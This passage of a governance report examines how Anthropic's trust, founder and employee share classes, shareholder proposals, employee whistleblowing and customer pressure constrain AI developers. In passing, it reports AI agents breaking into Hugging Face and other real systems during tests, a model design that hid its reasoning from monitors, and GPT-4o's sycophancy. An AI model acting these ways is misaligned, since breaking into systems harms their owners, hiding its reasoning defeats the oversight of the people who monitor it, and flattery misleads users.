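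Trustees may also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the request would cost far more than it was worth. It must also notify the trust before certain major actions. The charter in force before the listing required five calendar days' notice for a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outsider's reading on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI, by comparison, must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice.

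The trust does not run Anthropic or set its strategy, and it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It could only appoint directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. The prospectus also does not clearly establish who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule reserving that decision for the board.

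This matters because a company can release a model much faster than trustees can replace its directors. OpenAI's safety committee can order the company to halt a particular release, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors or find new ones who agreed with them, and by then the model might already be public. The safety policy gives the trustees some specific powers, but these don't make up for the lack of a power to halt releases, because the board can amend the policy without the trustees' consent.

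### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, divides the company's shares into five classes. The final prospectus in November kept the same basic division.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
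| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Holders of Anthropic's Class N shares give up their votes, but the shares generally become Class A if they sell them to an unconnected buyer. OpenAI's Class N shares are unrelated and give its foundation control.

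Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only Class A shares were for sale. Buyers paid $83 a share, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Some other technology companies also have special voting shares for founders. Anthropic's structure is unusual because the founders have a majority in general votes but no vote on most of the board seats.

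The founder share (Class F) was added after the first confidential draft of the prospectus, in which the trust held control, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

### Why public shareholders cannot outvote the founders

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the total. If all Class A shares together have A votes, the founder share has F votes, where

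F ÷ (F + A) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A.

For every 1,000 votes in Class A, the founder share therefore has 1,004. If every Class A shareholder opposed Founder LLC, they would lose 49.9% to 50.1%. Issuing more Class A shares would not change the result, because if Class A had 2,000 votes, the founder share would have 2,008.

The founders also own Class A shares, which increase their lead. Based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven held about 3.2% of that class after the listing, or 1.6% of all votes. Together these shares add about 11.2 points to the 50.1%, giving the founders about 61.3% of the votes if all seven agree.

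The founders control the special share through Founder LLC, where each of the seven members has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so any four members can direct the 50.1% on those decisions, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. If the members cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Ordinary shareholders could then decide the result, but they cannot cause a deadlock themselves. With seven members, a yes-or-no vote can deadlock only if someone is absent or abstains, or if a seat is vacant.

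The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' votes do not count towards them. Class A and Class F shares together can fill only the other three. The trust can replace all four of its directors, but it generally has no vote on proposals put to shareholders. If its directors vote together, they can outvote the other three.

The founder share has no expiry date, but it can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Eligibility appears to depend on keeping a minimum holding, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which cites The Information. Once the founder share ended, the trust would keep its board seats, and Class A shareholders would elect the three other directors and decide general matters. KSL's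 *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the elected directors at once.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, according to Morley and colleagues, there were three ways to change the trust's powers. Trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. Trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent.

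Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the required majority as 75% of the voting power until November 2025, and the site's entry for the following period gives 85%. An alternative route depended on the founders, and from November 2025 it required 75% of the voting common stock they held. These figures come from the old charter and may not be current, because Anthropic rearranged its shares for the listing.

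After reading the October filing, the blogger Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if they act with the employees. That fits the limited voting rights of Class E, which The Information had described before the filing as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Libnanews adds that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment. Neither Libnanews nor Mowshowitz's list of main findings gives the new majorities or makes clear whether shareholders in general can still remove the trust's powers.

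Even if the old 85% rule still applies, outside investors would need votes from some founders. If the founder share counts in that vote, everyone except the founders has 38.7% of the votes. If only Class A counts, the seven founders hold about 22.4% and everyone else about 77.6%. Either way, the non-founders would fall short of 85%. Under the earlier 75% rule, they could have narrowly won a vote that counted only Class A.

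The listing therefore seems to leave the strongest check on the trust with people the trust is supposed to oversee. Employees could still restrain the founders by withholding consent if the two groups disagreed about safety. But most of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board in 2023, which is a reason not to count on employees to do this.

### Guardians who do too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter examine "self-appointed mission guardians", people such as trustees who answer to no electorate and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually worry that these guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing by resisting founders, investors and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter take that danger seriously but think critics have overlooked the risk that guardians will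 pursue their mission recklessly. They argue that the same lack of accountability lets guardians do too much, which may harm investors and defeat the mission itself.

Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers organised counter-boycotts, several US states sold their holdings in Unilever, and the directors and Unilever sued each other.

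The directors had wanted to stop sales in Israel and the territories it controlled. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee what it needed to continue those sales permanently. Unilever also lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth, according to Fried and Reiter. In 2025 it spun off its ice-cream businesses. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, which nearly destroyed the investors' stake. Some of the researchers reported to be the most safety-minded eventually left to start competitors.

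Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic was much less likely to suffer this fate because of its "kill switch", the right of a large majority of shareholders to end the trust and remove its directors. Trustees who know about this right should be more careful, and investors can dismiss them if they are not.

Two cases are not much evidence, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before its public breakdown. A company of Unilever's size can also lose billions in value for several reasons at once. The lesson of the OpenAI case depends partly on why the board dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently one reason, whereas the later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

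In both cases, somebody also overrode the guardians without a kill switch. Giving investors another way to override guardians would protect the investors' money, but it would protect the mission only when the guardians were wrong about what the mission required.

Fried and Reiter also wrote about Anthropic before the listing. Outside investors probably can no longer use the switch without the founders, if they can use it at all. A trustee considering a fight with the company now mainly has to worry about whether the founders and employees would unite against her.

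The founders have a great deal to lose from excessive caution. At the offering price, each one's holding was worth about $20 billion. They have promised 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, but the rest would still be worth about $4 billion each. Trustees lose almost nothing if a model is delayed. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the founders' power to overrule the trustees makes wasteful delays less likely, but it also makes the company more likely to refuse worthwhile ones.

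### A trust that may be too weak

Other critics worry that Anthropic's trustees will rarely resist the company. The board chose the first trustees, and its directors still have a right to be heard on new ones. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission but also raised doubts about the trustees' independence.

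Mowshowitz questions the trust's expertise. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke's appointment partly supports this view, since running a central bank through a financial crisis is useful experience for judging institutions but not whether a model is deceiving its testers. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom made his career in AI. A trustee can ask Anthropic for information, but must know what to ask for and how to interpret the answer.

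Outsiders have also struggled to learn how much power the trust has. The LessWrong post on the old charter concluded that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the Class T share existed, although its author found this "crazy". An earlier version of the post had suggested that the trust might be powerless. Morley and colleagues had described a way for shareholders alone to change the trust. When careful readers disagree this much, users and the public have little hope of knowing who would win a dispute.

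Financial obligations add to the pressure on directors, whoever appoints them. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long delay to a profitable model would make it harder to pay those bills and meet such targets.

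The worry that the trust is too weak is compatible with Fried and Reiter's worry that it is too powerful. Replacing directors is drastic, so trustees may tolerate many small failures and then provoke a crisis over a large one. A power to delay particular releases, like the one OpenAI's safety committee has, would give the founders and employees less reason to end the trust.

### Anthropic's case for the design

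In its post introducing the trust, Anthropic based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it. The general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company. Ordinary company law gives only shareholders the right to elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have a strong incentive to put shareholders first. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, one with votes but no financial interest.

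Anthropic intended the trust for extreme situations and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business, where the company thought safety and commercial success usually went together. The trust might, for instance, make sure that managers had incentives to test models for catastrophic risks and protect them from hostile states, rather than put being first in the market above everything else.

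Anthropic also called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It therefore let shareholders change the design without the trustees' consent, because a new institution might have flaws that the trustees would not want to correct. The shareholder majority required for such changes would increase as the company gained experience and the stakes rose.

The founder share spreads power among Anthropic's seven founders, which is safer than leaving it in one person's hands, and no buyer can take over the company by collecting Class A shares. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the seven had stayed together for five years by the time of the listing. On the first day of trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and said it "will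 not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

The case for the founders' majority is strong with regard to outside investors. A fund that wants faster releases cannot outvote the founders, and Anthropic has warned buyers that it may forgo profits for its mission. But the majority does not protect against the founders' own mistakes. The Straits Times drew a comparison with Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety after years of resisting shareholder activists on the issue.

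The founder and employee shares are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original reasoning. In 2023 it expected the trust to become harder to overrule as AI grew more dangerous. If the founders and employees can now overrule it together, insiders have gained power over the trust just as the stakes have increased. Anthropic could reply that public investors brought a new danger and that its founders were the best available defence. That would justify a founder majority against those investors, but it would not explain why the founders also need a way to bypass the trustees.

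### Who can choose, remove or sue a trustee

The trustees choose new trustees, after consulting the company, and can decline to reappoint a colleague when her one-year term ends. Founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust, but they do not elect its members. Users, bystanders and governments have no vote at any stage, and the trustees do not have to consult the people whom the company's models might harm.

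The right to sue trustees is nearly as narrow. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no public official with a role like that of the attorneys general at OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees have a duty to consider people affected by the company's conduct, but the company and these shareholders are the ones who can ask a court to enforce that duty.

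Shareholders can also sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and public benefit. Since the listing, those suing have needed to hold at least $2 million in shares, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that investors may combine their holdings to reach this threshold. However, no law requires an independent audit that might give them evidence.

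Suppose an Anthropic model breaks into a hospital's computers during a test. The hospital could sue over the damage under ordinary law, or buy $2 million of shares and try to bring such a claim over later decisions. It could not vote for a trustee, demand a trustee's removal or make the trust replace a director. Among the people Anthropic's decisions can harm, its employees come closest to having power over the trust, but they can only help the founders overrule it.

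## Shareholders and employees

Shareholders of a listed company can put questions about AI to a vote, and employees can refuse to build systems that worry them. Both can do this without waiting for a trustee or an attorney general to act. But the shareholder vote may not be binding, and employees who object can lose their jobs.

### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a request by a shareholder for a vote at a company's annual meeting on a particular question. Most investors vote beforehand, using a proxy statement in which the company lists the questions and recommends how to vote. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, the company must print qualifying proposals there at its own expense. To file one, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years,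 or $25,000 for one year.

A company can omit a shareholder proposal on any of 13 grounds, but it has to show that one applies, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains. For example, it can omit a proposal about its "ordinary business", which might include how it tests a product. It can also omit a proposal on a subject that won too little support in earlier votes. If shareholders have voted on the subject twice in the past five years, the latest proposal must have won at least 15% of the vote.

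Shareholders word most proposals as requests because state law generally gives the board the job of running the company. A binding order to test models differently would usually be improper, and the company could omit it. The board can ignore a request even if it wins a majority, although its directors may lose votes at the next election.

OpenAI is not listed, so the rule does not apply to it. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, but investors who bought shares in the offering cannot meet even the shortest holding period until November 2027.

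### The SEC withdraws

Until recently, a company that wanted to omit a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they objected. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026), and all of them on 14 August 2026.

In 2025 Amazon tried to omit twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff agreed with it on five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 it tried to omit seven, and none reached a vote, as the investor adviser Glass Lewis found in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). SEC staff did not review Amazon's case for omitting those seven, though they might have agreed with it on some.

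Some filers have sued instead. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal in its proxy materials. Shareholders who can pay for a lawyer can thus enforce their right to a vote.

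On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. It argues that shareholders' voting rights are a matter for state law and that the rule exceeds its authority. Mondaq's *The SEC's Rule 14a-8 And Proxy Proposals* (2026) explains that without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal if state law and the company's bylaws allowed it, but she would have to pay to canvass other investors herself. The company could also use the general proxies it holds to vote against her, except where individual shareholders had ticked a box to stop it.

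Rule 14a-8 stays in force until the SEC finalizes its proposal to rescind it. Comments closed on 20 November, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the proposal to pass and opponents to sue (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). In a petition reported by ESG Dive, supporters called the rule "one of the few mechanisms through which dispersed owners can hold management to account". Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026), but other companies need not do the same. If the SEC rescinds the rule before November 2027, people who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering will never have been able to use it.

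### AI proposals and the founders' votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold 52.7% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, holds 60.8% of the votes there. At either company, any proposal the founders oppose fails, so the published result is weak evidence of what other investors want.

Their support can be estimated by assuming that the founders cast every vote against. If t is total support and v is the founders' share of the votes cast, support among everyone else is

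t ÷ (1 − v).

With 12% support and v = 60%, for example, 30% of the others voted in favour.

The figure for v must be a share of the votes cast. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, gives 14.18 billion votes in existence and 12.37 billion cast on the shareholder proposals. Page and Brin hold 52.7% of all votes in existence, which is about 60.4% of the votes cast, leaving 39.6% for other shareholders. A proposal on AI training data won 12.2% of the vote, so estimated support among the other shareholders is 12.2 ÷ 0.396, or 31%. The estimate rises to 37.6% if everyone else with Alphabet's special ten-vote shares also opposed the proposal.

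The table shows the main AI-related votes. The Microsoft figure comes from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign document for that proposal. The Meta estimate is a minimum because it uses the founder's share of all votes, including those not cast.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | 2025 | 2026 | Support outside the founders, 2026 |
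|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of improper data use in AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 31% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | No vote | 9.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet | More disclosure on climate goals, given data centres' power use | 8.2% | 7.3% | 19% |
| Alphabet | Formal duty for the audit committee to oversee AI | No vote | 3.7% | 9% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | No vote | 1.5% | 4% |
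| Meta | Report on the risks of improper data use in AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 20.1% | 18.4% | No founder majority |
| Microsoft | Report on whether its checks stop customers misusing AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% | Vote due 8 December | No founder majority |

Microsoft's shareholders also voted in 2025 on AI data use, ethics in training data and AI tools for oil and gas production, according to Boardroom Alpha. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists the four proposals on the 2026 ballot, including the human rights proposal. The board opposes all four. The filers of the human rights proposal now hold more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million a year earlier.

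Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, even as the number of proposals grew. Glass Lewis attributes the weak votes on AI governance to shareholders' reluctance to override a board unless the filer has found a clear problem and a sensible solution. That is plausible, since most of Alphabet's shareholders other than the founders were willing to oppose the founders by supporting a proposal to give every share one vote, but not by supporting AI proposals.

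None of the proposals in the table called for a company to hold back a dangerous model or change a capability threshold. Most called for a report, and Alphabet's board usually answered that existing policies or disclosures covered the subject.

There is little sign that the votes changed anything. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and then cited it in opposing the audit committee proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal may have prompted Alphabet to act before the vote, but a lawsuit is a more likely cause. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee to settle shareholders' claims about its compliance with competition law.

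In September 2025, more than two months before the vote, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. It did so after the Guardian had reported that the unit used the services for mass surveillance and Microsoft's own staff had protested.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the most popular AI proposal at Alphabet, on data use, to return in 2027. The company may now be able to omit it under the 15% requirement, because shareholders have voted on it twice and it has not reached that level. To reach 15%, the proposal would need about 38% of the votes not held by the founders. Anthropic's founders have about 61% of general votes, so proposals there would face a similar difficulty.

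### What employees can do

Employees know things that shareholders cannot learn from a proxy statement. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May 2026, about two months before Hugging Face announced a break-in. Experienced researchers are also scarce and can usually find work at a rival. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI showed how much employees can achieve when most of them threaten to leave.

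The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that pressure from staff has achieved a remarkable amount for the little effort people have put into it. He says that many people inside the companies want to act well, and that managers fear staff who come to see their employer as the villain will be harder to keep and replace. His argument is more convincing for public controversies than for technical decisions that only a few people know about. A single researcher who resigns over a test may change nothing, and she can no longer see what the company does next. If the most worried people leave, those who stay will also be less inclined to object.

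Employees at rival companies can strengthen each other's objections. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their employers to keep limits on military uses of AI, after Anthropic refused to drop its own. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that the government was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. A developer can more easily blame its rivals for a decision when it does not know that their employees also oppose that decision.

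### Right to Warn and Pacing the Frontier

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many AI risks were not yet illegal. They asked developers to accept four principles:

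- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter created no new rights. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe making even this request openly.

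Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One copy lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total the next day. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that work.

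The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but their views on pacing differed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to responding in a panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted to slow what he called a deadly race.

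Anthropic welcomed the agreement, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. In its statement, quoted at length in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), OpenAI accepted that the world might one day need to slow the development of frontier models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised in its statement to change a safety policy.

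The support of so many executives gave the letter weight in Washington, but made it weaker as a check on the companies. Employees needed little courage to sign a letter that their chief executive had also signed, and the letter asked the government to act, rather than the companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. The risk that the letter describes would also reduce its signatories' influence, because a company that can automate most of its research will have less reason to fear that its researchers will quit.

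### Which disclosures the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. If a covered employee reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish her for reporting it or use a contract to stop her. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Covered employees can also report violations of the act, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

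The act covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices a problem, has to rely on more general laws. The act protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the authority to act on them, but not to journalists or outside evaluators.

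European protection is broader. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU AI Act, including contractors and former staff. It can also protect people who go public, usually if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people nationwide who report serious AI dangers to the authorities or their employer. It would also stop companies from making them waive that protection.

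The difference between internal reports and outside conversations mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected a leak after a September article about the design of Astra, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder to see. The company suspected that the three had passed design details to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service.

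The three researchers OpenAI fired deny breaking any rules. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He said the company told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* published in full. The company denied that their safety concerns played any part in the firings, and said it had found a more serious breach than the researchers described.

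Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because OpenAI gave each person a different one. That is suspicious, but OpenAI may have withheld evidence to protect privacy or security, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. California's act might help Korbak if his internal warnings contributed to his dismissal, but probably not if OpenAI dismissed him over messages to Greenblatt or METR, even if those messages concerned a real danger.

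Other employees can be deterred from talking to outsiders even if they don't know who is right. Wang warned that staff who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Confidentiality rules have a proper purpose, since a leaked model design could help a careless rival. But an employee who cannot tell which technical details count as secret is safest telling outsiders nothing.

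Equity pay also discourages disclosure. Staff usually earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave or are dismissed. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so even former employees can generally sell them only when the company permits it. Neither arrangement forbids criticism, but both mean that falling out with the company can cost current and former staff a lot of money.

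### Whose interests shareholders and employees serve

Investors' interests differ. In the earlier worked example, the delay costs $200 million and reduces expected harm to the world by $500 million. An investor who owns shares only in the developer would oppose it.

Now suppose that a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, and that the other companies would bear 40% of the harm, on top of the developer's 10%. The delay costs the fund $2 million and saves it 1% of half the $500 million, or $2.5 million, so the fund should want the delay. A widely invested fund can be a reasonable ally of outsiders when a disaster would damage the rest of the economy, but its calculation omits harm to people who own no shares. Filers of shareholder proposals appeal to investors' financial interests. The data proposal at Microsoft mentioned public welfare, but its filers also argued that it would lower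 regulatory risk and bring an advantage with consumers, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*.

Employees have most of their wealth in one company. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires who were looking for ways to give money away. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends giving AI workers more say, but warns that they may not reliably act in the public interest when so much money is at stake.

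An employee's direct financial incentive to oppose a single delay may be weaker than that warning implies. An employee with 0.001% of OpenAI's shares would have held about $8.5 million at the March 2026 valuation, and the delay in the example would reduce her wealth by about $1,500. Many people would give that up to prevent a serious risk to strangers. But she could lose her job and all the shares she has not yet earned if she spoke out against her managers, so she may favour caution and still keep quiet.

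A formal vote would reduce that personal risk. The Collective Intelligence Project points out that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes. German law reserves seats for workers on the supervisory boards of large companies. Anthropic's employee shares carry votes only on certain limited matters. A director elected by staff could question a cancelled safety test with more knowledge than most trustees have, but would still answer to colleagues whose savings depend on the company.

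## Users and large customers

Customers can put pressure on an AI developer by complaining or switching to a competitor. ChatGPT subscribers did both in August 2025 and got an old model back within days. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts and barred its other suppliers from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon work.

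### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked how customers choose between exit (leaving a firm) and voice (trying to change it) when the firm's product gets worse. Exit is easy for a customer and reduces the firm's revenue, but it carries hardly any information. OpenAI cannot tell from a cancelled subscription whether the subscriber disliked the price, the refusals or a military contract. A customer who complains gives reasons, but complaining takes effort, and each customer would rather somebody else did it. Loyalty, an attachment that delays exit, gives complaints more time to work.

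Easy exit can weaken voice because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The shippers who would have complained loudest had already switched, and the state covered the railway's losses. Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 50 read its safety policy and write in about its weaknesses. If all 50 move to a rival, the developer loses 5% of its revenue and nearly all its informed criticism. A company funded partly by investors may hardly notice the loss of revenue. But managers can also safely ignore customers who have nowhere else to go, so complaints work best when they come from people who could leave but have not yet done so.

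In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974), Hirschman pointed out that exit may not reveal that customers are unhappy. If every supplier is equally poor, customers switch between them, and each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The same could easily happen with AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into real systems during tests, so a customer who leaves one of them over this has little reason to prefer the other two.

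Hirschman also expected people to complain about some faults more than others. If a food tastes worse, customers switch brands, but if it endangers health, some of them protest, because working for the public good can feel like a reward in itself. AI users have not followed this pattern very well so far. The GPT-4o revolt was mainly about losing a familiar chatbot and its manner. Users noticed that loss at once, but they have no similar way to notice that a developer has left its monitors off during a test.

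People harmed by a product they never used have no exit, and even a customer who leaves escapes only part of the problem. Hirschman observed that parents who move a child to a private school still live among people whom the state schools educate. Someone who cancels ChatGPT because she fears an engineered pandemic remains just as exposed to one. Her cancellation can protect her only if OpenAI changes its conduct to win back her $20 a month.

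### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025) noted the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that complaints about losing it dominated OpenAI's public question session on Reddit. By 11 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that subscribers had been cancelling as well as complaining.

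OpenAI soon made further concessions to paying users, who could cancel their subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, it added GPT-4o to their model menus by default, restored access to three other models and worked on a "warmer" personality for GPT-5. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed GPT-4o again.

The subscribers got OpenAI to reverse a decision about which products to sell. The warmer personality was a small change in model behaviour, and OpenAI also runs formal consultations on model behaviour. The dispute did not involve the Preparedness Framework.

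The complaints were probably more useful to OpenAI than the cancellations. Hirschman argued that voice matters most when producers are still learning what a good service is, and gave day care for small children as an example. OpenAI seems to have misjudged how attached people were to GPT-4o. It later wrote that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and tone.

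Users influenced OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o, but its return did not clearly make them safer. Critics had called one version of the model close to sycophantic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and a chatbot that flatters people can reinforce a delusion. Some users and their families have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

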